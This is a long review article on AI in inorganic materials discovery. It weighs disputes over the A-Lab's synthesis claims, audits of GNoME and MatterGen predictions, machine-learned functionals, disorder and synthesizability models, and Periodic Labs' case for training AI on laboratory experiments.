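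The correction treats a sample as a confirmed success if its pattern cannot be fitted well without the target or a disordered version of it, so the new count settles less than it seems to. The group acknowledges that many samples contain prominent by-products. Under this definition, many of the compounds that Leeman's group calls known and disordered can be successes, and the two groups mostly disagree about what to call them. They also disagree about what some samples contain, such as the one for Ba₂ZrSnO₆ if it is among the 36.

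The A-Lab's robotic work is still an achievement. The lab made most of its targets, or disordered versions of them, at about two a day. People chose the targets, loaded powders and containers, cleaned sample holders and fixed faults. Faults occurred at an average rate of 3.9% over 2,455 samples in a year and a half. The recipe software had no access to earlier reports of the targets.

The claim that the laboratory could reliably identify what it had made is much weaker. The group found that the laboratory's program had reached an unsupported conclusion for four of 40 compounds, and critics found far more. Leeman and colleagues point out that if people have to analyse every pattern, an automated laboratory may be no faster than an ordinary one.

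### Two audits of AI predictions

In April 2024, Cheetham and Seshadri tested a sample of GNoME's 384,870 released crystals for credibility, novelty and usefulness. According to The Stack (2024), they found little evidence of any compound that passed all three tests. Besides the thousands of actinium compounds, they objected to the many crystals whose structures are already in the ICSD with different elements, and to the many that, like TbSmSeO₂, are ordered in the prediction but would not be in a real sample.

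Cheetham and Seshadri wrote that the method's overall compositions were credible and that they expected the list to include some strikingly novel compounds, though they had yet to find one. Robert Palgrave, one of Leeman's co-authors, was harsher. He told 404 Media (2024) that the list includes H₂O₁₁, which he said most high-school students could see was wrong.

Google DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by all the claims in its paper, that scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials, and that it had deliberately put new elements into known structures. The last point fairly answers part of the criticism. Chemists count a new combination of elements in a known structure type as a new compound, and GdPt₂Ge, one of the Florida group's three successes, is an example. But the reply does not address the mixing of similar ions.

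The MatterGen dispute concerns a single sample. Zeni and colleagues predicted TaCr₂O₆, an oxide with one tantalum atom for every two chromium atoms, and reported making a disordered version of it. Juelsholt (2026) argues in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that the sample is TaCrO₄, a compound first reported in 1971, in which tantalum and chromium share the same sites in equal amounts. The two published structures look different only because one is rotated by 90° relative to the other. Once they are aligned, their oxygen positions agree to within measurement error.

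Juelsholt also refitted the published diffraction pattern and found that 43% of the metal atoms were tantalum, not the 33% that Zeni and colleagues reported. The sample also contained about 10% chromium oxide by weight, compared with 2% in the original analysis. Juelsholt attributes the difference to the original fit, which treated the atoms as motionless. Atoms vibrate, which weakens the diffraction peaks, and a fit that ignores this can compensate by changing the proportions of elements at a site.

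If the chemists weighed out two chromium atoms per tantalum atom, a product with 10% leftover chromium oxide would have a main compound with about 40% tantalum. With 2%, the figure would be about 34%. Both analyses are therefore roughly self-consistent, and which one is right depends on how much chromium oxide was left over. Juelsholt's fit is better and physically more sensible, but it needed a correction for an instrument whose details Zeni and colleagues had not described. Juelsholt recommends measuring the sample again.

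The subtitle of Juelsholt's paper, that MatterGen "predicts compounds from the training dataset", is a little too strong. The training data contain three ordered versions of TaCrO₄, and the disordered one is in the larger collection that Zeni and colleagues used to check for novelty. All four have equal amounts of tantalum and chromium. Juelsholt agrees that nobody had reported the exact composition TaCr₂O₆, but objects that it is one more point in a known series of mixtures.

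Juelsholt did not contact Zeni and colleagues before publishing, so the paper contains no reply from them. Zeni and colleagues had already described the sample as disordered and warned that disorder was a problem for MatterGen. The only other previously reported compounds Juelsholt found among MatterGen's public predictions were some iron-based oxides, which Zeni and colleagues had already flagged as probable ordered versions of disordered ones. The dispute therefore removes MatterGen's only laboratory example of a new compound, but it is little evidence about the rest of its output.

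### Four ways to count

The Berkeley group and its critics used different rules for what counts as new and for what counts as making a target. The difference matters for the magnesium nickel oxide Mg₃NiO₄. In the predicted crystal, magnesium and nickel have separate sites, which should produce a diffraction peak at about 21.1°. The sample has no such peak. Its unit cell is between those of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide in size, exactly as expected for a random three-to-one mixture. The supplement to the A-Lab paper cites a 1992 study in which physicists made and measured a disordered mixture with the same proportions.

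| What counts as a success | Mg₃NiO₄ | A-Lab total |
|---|---|---|
| The target or a disordered version, if new to the platform | Yes | 38 of 57, two of them made by hand |
| The target or a disordered version, if the group found no earlier report of it or a close relative | No, reported in 1992 | At most 4 of 57 |
| The predicted crystal, if absent from the 2021 copy of the ICSD | No, disordered | 3 of 58, one of them made by hand |
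| The predicted crystal, if nobody had reported it | No, for both reasons | 0 of 58 |

The first two totals come from the Berkeley group's results and literature list, and the other two come from Leeman and colleagues. The bottom row shows the standard that Di Gianluca and colleagues applied to their own 34 targets.

The Berkeley group accepts disordered versions because the databases list only ordered structures, even for compounds that may be disordered. Leeman and colleagues reply that order changes magnetic, catalytic and electrical properties, so the ordered and disordered versions are different materials.

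Even if the Berkeley group is right about that, its original claim treated order inconsistently. Mg₃NiO₄ looked new because its ordered structure was not in the ICSD, but the group counted it as made although the sample was disordered. If order matters, the prediction failed, and if it does not, the compound was not new, because physicists had made it by 1992. Applying either rule consistently removes most of the 41 new compounds.

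TaCr₂O₆ is harder to classify because its exact composition had not been reported. It would count as new under a rule based only on composition, but that rule would also let anyone "discover" unlimited compounds by slightly changing the proportions of a known mixture. Juelsholt proposes counting a new mixture only if nobody had considered those elements or that range of proportions, or if the exact composition gives a better property. TaCr₂O₆ fails both tests. Zeni and colleagues were looking for a material that resists compression, and they measured a bulk modulus of 169 GPa for their sample, below the published 181 GPa for TaCrO₄. MatterGen's laboratory score is one of four if disordered and closely related compounds count, and zero of four if they do not.

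The Berkeley group's literature list allows a comparison that neither side makes. For 44 of the 57 targets, the group found an earlier report of the same or a closely related composition. The A-Lab's robots appeared to make 36 of these (82%), and four of the other 13 (31%). Both counts include any of the four inconclusive compounds that fall in that group, and Leeman and colleagues consider the evidence inadequate for all four successes with no earlier report. The gap could be smaller, because the critics' challenge gave the group more reason to search the older literature for its successes than for its failures. But it is large enough to suggest that the headline rate of 63% mostly measures how well the A-Lab could make compounds that were already known or closely related to known ones.

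## Can better calculation close the gap?

The three quick checks that the Florida group worked out in hindsight are the best evidence that better calculation could prevent many laboratory failures. Even a calculation that is often wrong can be worth running, because it takes less time than an experiment. Schlesinger and colleagues estimate that assessing one material's stability and possible recipes takes hours with DFT and minutes with a learned interatomic potential, while an experiment takes days.

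### Screening in stages

Researchers can save computing time by running demanding calculations only on candidates that have passed less demanding tests. In July 2026 An and colleagues did this for 894 compounds that researchers had reported as stable in 2022 after a machine-learning search.

| Stage | What it removed | Compounds left |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the list | 142 rare-earth compounds, 72 duplicates, 75 entries already in the Materials Project, 2 faulty structures | 603 |
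| Rebuilding the PBE hulls with more competitors | Compounds 1 meV per atom or more above the hull | 298 |
| Vibrations and simulated heating, with a learned potential | Crystals that fail either test | 166 |
| Recalculating the hulls with SCAN | Compounds 1 meV per atom or more above the new hull | 109 |
| Ranking | Compounds with small margins or in little-explored systems | 25 |

An's group dropped the rare-earth compounds because DFT describes some of their electrons poorly, which is not evidence that they are unstable. A fair survival rate therefore excludes them, which gives 109 of 603, or 18%. Rebuilding the hulls removed 305 compounds, more than all the later stability tests together, and used the same functional as the original search.

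The ranking gives equal weight to a compound's margin below the hull and to the number of competing compounds already known in the same set of elements. A new competitor is less likely to turn up in a set that many people have already searched.

The group did not try to make any of the 25 compounds, so the experimental support for the method comes from older measurements. SCAN correctly predicts that NiCl₃ is unstable, whereas PBE predicts that it is stable. For barium iodide, BaI₂, PBE wrongly favours a hypothetical structure and places the known one 9 meV per atom above the hull, while SCAN places the known structure on the hull and the hypothetical one 14 meV per atom above it. An and colleagues chose these two examples to illustrate the method, so they do not show how often SCAN is right. Of the entries that the group discarded at the start, 59 matched compounds that the Materials Project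 lists as experimentally made. Running those 59 through the later stages would have been a broader check, showing how often the tests reject a real compound.

SCAN may also add less than these examples suggest. It improves on PBE mainly when compounds are compared with pure elements, such as the chlorine gas that NiCl₃ would release as it broke down. The two functionals do about equally well when compounds are compared only with other compounds, which is why An's ranking uses PBE margins.

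Machine learning can reduce the computation needed to use the better functionals. Huang and colleagues collected 380,190 crystals with both PBE and r²SCAN energies and trained a network on the difference to convert PBE energies to the r²SCAN scale. Compared with measured formation energies, the average error is 164 meV per atom for PBE and 87 for r²SCAN, so even a perfect conversion would leave an average error of 87 meV per atom.

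### Learning the functional itself

To get below that, researchers need a better functional. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, trained a neural network called Skala to serve as one. Skala computes the exchange-correlation energy as

E = −(3/4)(6/π)^(1/3) ∫ (ρ↑^(4/3) + ρ↓^(4/3)) f dr,

where ρ↑ and ρ↓ are the densities of electrons with each direction of spin. If f were 1 everywhere, this formula would treat each point as part of a uniform gas of electrons, one of the oldest approximations in the field. In r²SCAN, f is a formula that depends only on the electrons at the point itself. In Skala, f is the output of the network, which also uses information from other points around the same atom.

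The training data are about 400,000 energy differences between molecules and their fragments or reaction products. The Microsoft team calculated them with methods that solve the quantum equations far more accurately than DFT but take far more computation. On a standard benchmark of reactions among main-group elements, which exclude the transition metals, Skala's average error is 2.8 kilocalories per mole, or about 0.12 eV per reaction. That is lower than the error of the best hybrid functionals, a type that takes more computation, but above the usual target of 1 kilocalorie per mole. Accuracy improved as the team added training data, so it may improve further with more.

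For inorganic crystals the results are mixed. The training data contain no solids, but Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues (2026), in *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K*, tested the same network on several kinds of solid. It did very well on 13 forms of ice, with an average error of 1.16 kilojoules per mole (about 4 meV per atom) against a highly accurate simulation method. But ice consists of molecules that attract each other weakly, so it resembles the training data more than an oxide or an alloy does. The network also predicted band gaps, the energies that electrons need before they can conduct, about as well as the hybrid functionals do.

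For each of ten solids with stronger bonds, including silicon, magnesium oxide and lithium chloride, Skala predicted a unit cell that was too small. The average error in edge length was 0.073 to 0.084 ångströms, depending on the settings, or roughly 1.5%. The group did not calculate whether any of these solids would be stable against competing materials, and none contains a transition metal, so the tests don't show whether Skala would improve the convex hull.

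Making a calculation more accurate for one property can make it less accurate for another. *Agentic AI for Density-Functional Development* (2026) describes AI agents that redesigned the r²SCAN functional. The average error in the band gaps of 24 solids fell from 1.26 to 0.96 eV, but the error in cell length for a set of 20 solids rose from 0.029 to 0.075 ångströms. The best functional from a random search had errors of 1.02 eV and 0.069 ångströms, so the agents had little advantage over random search.

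Pototschnig and colleagues recommend extending the training to accurate calculations on solids, which take a lot of computing time but require no laboratory synthesis. The strongest argument for computation is that the errors in the energies come from an approximation, so a more exact calculation can reveal and correct them.

### Predicting disorder

Even an exact functional would give only the energy of the arrangement of atoms that the researcher supplied. To find out whether two elements will share sites, a researcher can calculate the energies of many arrangements, fit a formula that estimates the energy of any other, and simulate the atoms trading places at furnace temperature. Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, judge that this requires too much computation for searches of large databases. They instead trained a network to estimate the chance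 of disorder from the chemical formula alone.

In 35% of 118,684 crystals from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), all measured at room temperature and normal pressure, two or more elements share a site. Similar elements mix most often, especially the rare-earth metals, while positive and negative ions almost never do. But similarity alone is not enough to predict mixing. A rule that uses only the pair of elements most likely to mix is right for 75% of the test crystals, compared with 65% for guessing that every crystal is ordered.

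The network is right in 90% of cases. It represents each element by a list of numbers that encodes its chemistry, multiplied by the element's share of the formula. It processes the elements in order of how strongly they attract electrons, then outputs a probability. This lets it take the whole formula into account, so it can give different answers for the same two metals in an oxide and in an alloy.

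Jakob and colleagues then applied the network to 554,054 GNoME crystals on or within 1 meV per atom of the hull. It classified 80% to 84% of them as disordered, compared with 39% to 47% of the Materials Project crystals that have no match in the ICSD. The lower figure in each range counts only crystals with a predicted probability of disorder of at least 70%. At that cutoff, the network wrongly flagged just under 5% of the ordered crystals in the ICSD test. If that error rate held for GNoME, false alarms would explain very little of the result.

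It may not hold, because GNoME's compositions are unlike those in the training data, as Jakob and colleagues point out. GNoME was designed to avoid compositions already in the computed databases, which started from ordered ICSD crystals. The remaining compositions may have been the ones most prone to disorder.

Jakob and colleagues tested their network on two sets of unfamiliar compounds. It flagged as disordered 16 of 23 A-Lab products that have known disordered versions, and nine of ten GNoME crystals that Cheetham and Seshadri had picked at random and judged artificially ordered. Both sets contain only compounds that critics considered disordered, so a program that called everything disordered would have scored higher. The Florida experiments are a better test because they include both outcomes. Di Gianluca and colleagues got disordered versions of most of the targets that the network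 gave more than a 50% chance of disorder, and of only one of the other 20. However, the sample is small, and arc melting favours disorder.

GNoME's many four- and five-element crystals explain part of its high figure, since compounds with more elements are more often disordered. But even among three-element crystals, the same network flags 59% to 65% of GNoME's and only 35% to 39% of Alexandria's, according to *AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database* (2025). The metals in GNoME's crystals are another reason for suspicion. In *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025), a different model selected 55,619 four-element GNoME crystals as likely to be makeable, and 81% of them contain three or more metals, compared with 23% of the four-element crystals that chemists have made. In most of that 81%, at least two of the metals have radii within 15% of each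 other, which makes it easier for them to share sites.

*Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) searched directly for known disordered relatives and found them for only 0.73% of a GNoME sample, a far lower number. This is a lower bound, because the method cannot detect disorder in a family of compounds that nobody has made. The true share for GNoME is uncertain, but it is probably well over half.

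A material predicted to be disordered may still be useful, but its calculated properties may be wrong. The network cannot predict which elements will mix or what properties the mixed crystal would have. According to *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026), researchers have begun to train generators directly on the ICSD's disordered crystals so that the programs can propose disordered materials.

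### Learning from compounds that chemists have made

Other models try to predict synthesizability directly. The obvious way to train one is on examples of compounds that chemists can and cannot make, but there are few examples of the second kind because chemists seldom publish failures. A compound missing from the databases may be impossible to make, or nobody may have tried.

Most developers use positive-unlabeled learning to work around this. They treat compounds that chemists have made as positive examples and everything else as unlabeled. In one common version, the program temporarily treats a random batch of unlabeled compounds as failures and trains a classifier on them and the positive examples. It repeats this with many batches and averages the scores, so an unlabeled compound that consistently resembles the positive examples scores high.

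The same shortage makes the models hard to test. Schlesinger and colleagues examined four, each of which recognizes about 80% to 90% of the known compounds held back from its training, but a model that labeled every compound synthesizable would recognize 100%.

To get around this, Schlesinger and colleagues used energies to identify compounds that are very unlikely to form. Besides the energy above the hull, they used a measure of how well a recipe favours its target, where lower values are better. It combines the energy released when the target forms with the driving force for competing products and for reactions with leftover precursors. LaNb₃O₉ scores 102 meV per atom and LaGaO₃ scores 40. Of 2,495 published syntheses, 92% scored below 100. The group then generated 2,673 hypothetical oxides and compared the models' predictions with these limits.

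| Test | Oxides that pass, of 2,673 | Pass rate among the 679 oxides over 200 meV per atom above the hull |
|---|---|---|
| PU-CGNF model | 77% | 56% |
| SynCoTrain model | 72% | 66% |
| PU-CGCNN model | 50% | 39% |
| SynthNN model | 14% | Close to zero |
| Less than 100 meV per atom above the hull | 40% | None |
| Below 100 meV per atom on both measures | 16% | None |

Making even one of the oxides in the last column would be exceptional, yet three of the models predict that 39% to 66% of them can be made. All four models agree on only 14% of the full set. SynthNN's predictions are closest to the thermodynamic limits, but they also rule out three-quarters of the 136 oxides on the hull, so its threshold may be too high. The limits are also rough, because they come from successful syntheses, the energies come from an older learned potential, and the recipe measure covers only two solid precursors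 at a time. Schlesinger and colleagues conclude that the current models are probably no more useful than the energies themselves.

### A laboratory test of a synthesizability model

*A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, by Prein, O'Leary and colleagues, is one of the few studies that tested such a model in the laboratory. The group, from the Paris company Altrove and the Technical University of Munich, scored 4.4 million crystals from the Materials Project, GNoME and Alexandria. One network scored each crystal's formula and another its structure, and the program averaged the two rankings.

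About 15,000 crystals ranked highly enough and contained no platinum-group metals. Keeping only non-toxic oxides left about 500. A language model searched the web for compounds that chemists had already made, and experts removed other unpromising candidates, which left 80. The group chose 24 with similar recipes so that they could share a furnace. Networks trained on published recipes picked the precursors and temperatures. Eight samples stuck to their crucibles, and seven of the other 16 contained the target. The experiments took only three days.

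Di Gianluca and colleagues read the paper as reporting that six of the seven were already known. The seventh appears to be a form of Y₂MnFeO₆, which made up 3.3% of its sample. Chemists had already made the same composition in three other structures. None of the 16 attempts produced a new compound under the Florida group's rule that the target must be the largest phase in the sample.

The result is still some evidence for the model. Three of the compounds that formed were known to chemists but mislabelled as "theoretical" in the Materials Project, the source of the training labels. The model ranked them highly anyway, so it seems to have learned something about what known compounds have in common. It is harder to say how much the score helped, because Prein and colleagues did not try to make any compounds that the model had ranked low. In earlier work, they tried to make nine candidates chosen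 by a formula-only model, and none formed. Most were unrealistic alternative structures for well-known compounds.

A model that learns from known compounds may also favour familiar chemistry. Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery*, measured how far computed crystals lie from the ones chemists have made. They placed 167,500 ICSD crystals on a map that puts similar structures close together, and sorted them into families. They then froze the map at 2010 and checked where other crystals would fall on it. About 61% of the structures that experimenters reported later fell inside an existing family, compared with 36% of GNoME's public sample. MatterGen's sample was about 13 percentage points below the experimental figure, and Alexandria's was about 37 points below.

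Hypothetical crystals in the Materials Project, which mostly come from older methods, scored the same as GNoME's. The gap is therefore more between computed and experimental crystals than between AI and other methods. It also remained when Nguyen and colleagues compared only crystals with the same proportions of elements.

The distant crystals may still be possible to make. Chemists tend to work near compounds they already know, so the map reflects their habits as well as the limits of nature. Used as a filter, it would keep 61% of the crystals that experimenters later reported and 36% of GNoME's, which would improve the odds only modestly. It would also discard the most unfamiliar proposals, which are the main reason to search by computer.

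### Designing the recipe instead of the structure

All of these methods start from a crystal and assess whether it can form. In *Beyond Structure*, Lambard (2026) proposes starting from the recipe instead. Lambard describes materials science as a chain, P → X → y, in which a recipe P produces a structure X, which has properties y. Researchers usually choose X for its calculated properties and then look for P. Lambard suggests training software to predict y from P, then using it to search for the recipe whose predicted properties are closest to the target.

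A laboratory could then attempt every proposal. Nobody would have to decide in advance whether the elements should be ordered, since the software would learn from whatever the recipe actually produces. It could even ignore the structure if that varies little from one recipe to another, but it would need to know the structure if small changes in a recipe produce different phases.

The difficulty is a shortage of data. Lambard considers predicting a structure from a recipe harder than predicting a property from a structure, because the outcome depends on the whole path of the reaction and even on the furnace or vessel. Yet the leading learned potentials train on thousands of times more examples than the A-Lab's recipe model did. New data accumulate slowly because identifying what formed is often the slowest step. Lambard expects existing methods to work well for adjusting temperatures and times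 in a known procedure, but thinks researchers have barely begun to solve the problem of inventing a procedure for a new inorganic material. Designing recipes first therefore makes experiments more important, because DFT cannot generate the training data.

### What calculation can reach

Calculation can reduce errors in the energies and test many more competing compounds, though it cannot prove that a hull is complete. It can also estimate the effects of heat and oxygen pressure for a chosen crystal and flag likely disorder, although the best tool for flagging disorder was trained on experimental structures. Di Gianluca and colleagues say that a full prediction would treat every system at furnace temperature, including its liquids and mixed crystals. Specialists already do this for individual systems with a method called CALPHAD, but it is not yet practical for all possible compositions.

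Slow reactions are much further beyond the reach of simulation. An and colleagues simulated each crystal for a nanosecond, which is long for the field, but a four-hour firing in the A-Lab lasts more than ten trillion times longer. The simulations also started with the finished crystal, whereas a chemist starts with grains of different powders, whose surfaces, defects and points of contact affect what forms. Schlesinger and colleagues consider the process too complex to model atom by atom. Calculated energies can still help chemists avoid precursors that form very stable intermediates, as they did for CaFe₂P₂O₉ in the A-Lab.

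Better calculation would therefore help more with some chemistries than others. Computed checks explain most of the Florida group's failures with metals, whereas the A-Lab's group blamed slow reactions for most of its failures with oxide and phosphate powders. The A-Lab's looser definition of success also hid some errors that a disorder model would have caught. To predict the slow reactions, models would need laboratory records of which precursors, temperatures and times failed and which worked.

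## Can a model learn materials science without a laboratory?

Liam Fedus and Ekin Dogus Cubuk think a model trained only on text and simulations will not become a good materials scientist. Fedus helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, and Cubuk led materials research at Google DeepMind and helped develop GNoME. In 2025 they founded Periodic Labs, a California company that trains AI on the results of its own experiments. It started with $300 million from investors and sells to the space, defence and semiconductor industries. Because the founders profit if others accept their argument, its premises need evidence from people without a financial interest in it.

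### The argument

The company called intelligence "necessary, but not sufficient" for science in its launch statement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025). The founders gave their reasons in an interview with their lead investor, Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz, transcribed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*. Fedus added the point about missing details in October 2026, according to the Chinese technology site 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026).

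- Published measurements conflict. One of the company's engineers found that reported values of a single physical property spanned many orders of magnitude.
- Researchers rarely publish failures, so a model sees almost nothing but successes.
- Papers leave out details that decide the outcome. Fedus says that the words "we synthesized this material" can hide a million choices.
- Discovery takes repeated trial. Cubuk says that a person shut in a room with no chance to test ideas wouldn't discover anything important either.

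They conclude that a model needs experiments as its training signal. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If the task is a sum, the program can compare the model's answer with the correct one. Periodic Labs wants the score to come from a laboratory, where robots try to make what the model proposes and instruments measure the result.

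Cubuk also explains why training a larger model on the same data would not be enough. A model's error E usually falls as a power of the amount of training data N:

E = aN^(−b)

This can hold for unfamiliar problems as well as for ones that resemble the training data, but b may be much smaller for the unfamiliar ones. Halving the error takes 2^(1/b) times as much data, which is four times as much if b is 0.5 and about a million times as much if b is 0.05.

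This is a good argument for training on data close to the problem, but those data need not come from a laboratory. For example, the learned potentials that fail on surfaces might improve if trained on more DFT calculations of surfaces. The case for experiments therefore depends on the four premises.

### Conflicting measurements

Suppose four groups measure how well an imaginary battery material conducts ions, and their results differ by a factor of up to 1,000.

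| Report | Conductivity (millisiemens per cm) | Logarithm | How the group prepared its pellet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | −2 | Pressed, not fired |
| B | 0.1 | −1 | Fired at 700 °C |
| C | 1 | 0 | Fired at 900 °C |
| D | 10 | 1 | Fired at 1100 °C |

A model trained only on the material's name and the conductivities, to minimize the squared error in the logarithm, will predict the average logarithm, −0.5. That is 0.32 millisiemens per centimetre, which nobody measured. The model's typical error on the four reports is 1.12 in the logarithm, or a factor of 13.

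A language model learns probabilities instead, and its average loss is lowest when it gives each value a probability of one quarter. That loss is ln 4, or about 1.39, and neither a larger model nor longer training can lower it. The model has learned the spread of the reports correctly, but not which one is right. The four numbers would be the same if D were correct and the other samples were badly made, or if A were correct and moisture had raised the other readings.

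More reports help only if their errors are independent. With 100 reports and the same spread, the uncertainty in the average falls to about 0.11 in log10 units, which is a factor of 1.3. But if most groups skip the firing step, the average settles on a value that is too low, and extra reports make the model more confident in that value.

Firing fuses the grains of powder, so the ions have fewer gaps to cross. From this and the last column, a model can work out that D is probably closest to the conductivity of the crystal itself, without a new experiment. If the groups had not reported how they prepared their pellets, someone would have to measure again. Some of the apparent noise in the literature therefore comes from missing details like these.

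Measured data vary in quality. Cubuk says, for example, that published values of the enthalpy of formation, which is close to the formation energy, are too noisy to train a useful model, and Midha (2025) repeats the claim in *Investing in Periodic Labs*. But the two collections of measured values that Bartel, Weimer and colleagues compared differ by only about 0.03 eV per atom, roughly 2% of a typical formation energy. A model could learn formation energies fairly well from such data, but it would have trouble predicting stability, which often depends on differences that small.

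The premise has better support in how researchers analyse their samples. Reeves-McLaren and Moth-Lund Christensen (2026), in *Data integrity in materials science in the era of AI*, estimate that 20–30% of materials characterization analyses contain errors. A model trained on papers containing these analyses learns which compound the chemists thought they had made, even when they were wrong. In the A-Lab's case, critics dispute most of the identifications.

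### What published recipes leave out

The Berkeley group that later built the A-Lab made the largest early attempt to learn synthesis from the literature. Its software first searched 4.2 million papers, and by 2020 had collected 31,782 solid-state reactions. Wenhao Sun, who worked on the project, later reviewed the collection with a colleague in *A critical reflection on attempts to machine-learn materials synthesis insights* (Sun and David, 2024). They conclude that models trained on it will be of limited use for making new materials.

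Many of the recipes are incomplete. The group checked 100 random paragraphs about solid-state synthesis and found that 30 did not list all the starting materials and products, so even an expert couldn't have reconstructed the reaction. Other omissions are harder to spot. Chemists told Sun and David that some metal compounds containing both oxygen and nitrogen are easier to make in winter than in summer, and that calcium carbonate can take a different form in a metal container than in a plastic one. Another said that the way someone grinds a powder can affect how a battery material performs. These are anecdotes, but a model can't learn such effects if nobody writes them down. David, Sun and Coley (2023), in *The promise and pitfalls of AI for molecular and materials synthesis*, call these unrecorded effects "unknown unknowns".

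The collection is also lopsided, with oxides making up 91.5% of it. Chemists know of compounds in 532 combinations of two metals with sulfur, but the collection has recipes for only 72 of these. For two metals with nitrogen, it has recipes for 19 of 296. Better recipes would be especially welcome for sulfides, since Narayan's group could not make any of the predicted sulfides and selenides it tried.

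Even for well-studied compounds, the recipes mostly reflect habit. The collection has 237 entries for the superconductor YBCO and its relatives, and 80% of them use barium carbonate, although synthesis with barium peroxide is much faster. Chemists have a reason to avoid the peroxide, because it slowly turns into carbonate in air and is then hard to weigh accurately. But a model trained on these recipes would be unlikely to suggest the peroxide, because so few of them use it.

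Models trained on the collection reproduce what chemists do. One predicted the firing temperature to within 100 °C in half of its attempts. Another included the published precursors in its first five suggestions 82% of the time. The best predictor of temperature was the melting point of the precursors, which matches an old rule that chemists should heat a mixture to at least a third to a half of that point. Sun and David suspect that the model learned the rule because chemists had used it to choose their temperatures. Predicted firing times may likewise reflect how convenient it is to leave a sample in the furnace overnight.

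Sun and David also cite an experiment by Jia and colleagues on metal oxides grown in hot water with organic molecules. How often chemists had used an ingredient was unrelated to how well it worked, and models trained on randomly chosen reactions did better than models trained on a larger set that people had chosen. This is among the evidence most favourable to Periodic Labs, because it shows that a smaller number of experiments designed for learning can be more useful than a larger number taken from ordinary research.

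### Learning from failures

Raccuglia, Elbert and colleagues (2016), a group at Haverford College in Pennsylvania, tested the value of failed experiments in *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments*. They used the notebooks of one laboratory that had spent a decade growing crystals containing vanadium, selenium, oxygen and an organic component. According to Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials*, the group entered nearly 4,000 reactions, many of them failures, and described each by nearly 300 properties. A program then learned to separate the conditions that produced crystals from those that did not.

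The group next tried combinations of ingredients new to the laboratory. The program's recommended conditions produced crystals 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions chosen by experienced chemists. The program's success rate did not depend on how closely the new organic ingredients resembled the old ones, according to ChemistryViews. The researchers also turned the program into a flowchart, from which they drew three new hypotheses about what controls the reactions. One was that the behaviour of sodium in the mixture becomes important when the organic component's electric charge is hard to shift.

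This is good evidence that failures are useful, though the gain over the chemists was modest, all the compounds came from one family, and growing crystals is easier than making a predicted compound. The result also shows that a group can learn from failures without a new laboratory, because the data were already in the notebooks. Sun and David say that chemists often need 10 to 30 trials to reach a recipe they can publish. If every reaction in the Berkeley collection took that many, chemists ran between 300,000 and 950,000 trials in total. The true number is probably lower, since many chemists reuse earlier recipes, but most of those trials were never published.

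Physics World's *New project takes aim at theory-experiment gap in materials data* describes a team that plans to collect such records by adding synthesis recipes and "failed" experiments to its database. But a failure is ambiguous without its details because, as Cubuk points out, a recipe that fails for one group may work for another that does something differently.

### Tacit knowledge

Some laboratory knowledge may be impossible to write down. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) draw on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's argument that experts know more than they can put into words. An experienced researcher may recognize that a curve has the wrong shape without being able to say how. Bisht and colleagues also list things that specialists in solid battery electrolytes know but rarely publish, such as which recipes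 reliably give unwanted by-products, which conductivity readings reflect the shape of the sample more than the material, and which families of compounds several groups have tried and abandoned.

Periodic Labs tried to record its scientists' work by asking them to wear cameras in the laboratory. They didn't like it, so the company switched to voice notes and uploaded notebooks. Recording is easier with robots, because their software logs every weight, temperature and time it sets, but the log will lack humidity unless someone installs a sensor. What a model learns from one set of furnaces may not hold in another laboratory or a factory.

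### Mathematics, proteins and physics

AI has advanced fastest in fields where checking an answer is quick or where good data already exist.

| Problem | How researchers check an answer | Existing record |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | A proof checker, in seconds | Published proofs, some in computer-checkable form |
| Predicting a protein's shape | Comparison with a measured structure | Decades of measured structures |
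| Predicting a crystal's stability | A DFT calculation, in hours, which gives only an estimate | Millions of calculations |
| Making a new solid | Synthesis and measurement, in days to months | Successful recipes and few failures |

Mathematics suits AI best because a proof checker accepts a proof or reports where it goes wrong. A model can therefore make and correct thousands of attempts without waiting for anyone. In 2026 AI agents solved several famous open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In October OpenAI released 722 more mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, some with computer-checked proofs. Fedus argues that no such checker can determine whether an alloy will crack when hot.

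Fedus also cites AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which succeeded because biologists had spent decades measuring protein structures. This supports the view that models need experimental data, but AlphaFold's developers did not need a laboratory of their own. Proteins are also an easier case. The order of a protein's building blocks largely determines its shape, and cells assemble all proteins in much the same way. The formula of an inorganic solid does not determine its structure, and the material that forms also depends on the recipe. Materials scientists have the ICSD for measured structures, but no similar database of recipes that includes failed attempts.

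Results in theoretical physics suggest that skill at theory is no longer the main limit. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right at an average cost of under $3. It still got 92% without internet access, so it had learned much of the relevant literature in training. Midha's 2025 description of AI models as "terrible at physics" is now wrong for calculations of this kind, but Midha tested how well models analyse experimental data, which *TheoPhysEval* didn't measure.

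The problems in the test mostly adapt known methods, and only four of the 50 concern the electronic structure of materials. Chandra and colleagues say that physicists also have to choose the right questions and turn them into calculations, and that agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

In *FrontierPhysics*, You, Ke and colleagues (2026) tested more of the research process. They gave agents 56 projects that physicists had carried out. For each project, the agents got a broad prompt but no method, and had to read the literature, plan the work, produce numerical results and write a paper. The best of the 26 combinations of model and settings passed 46 of its 168 attempts, or 27%. Experts who reviewed the failures mostly blamed weak rigour and a lack of expert intuition, and seldom a lack of physics knowledge.

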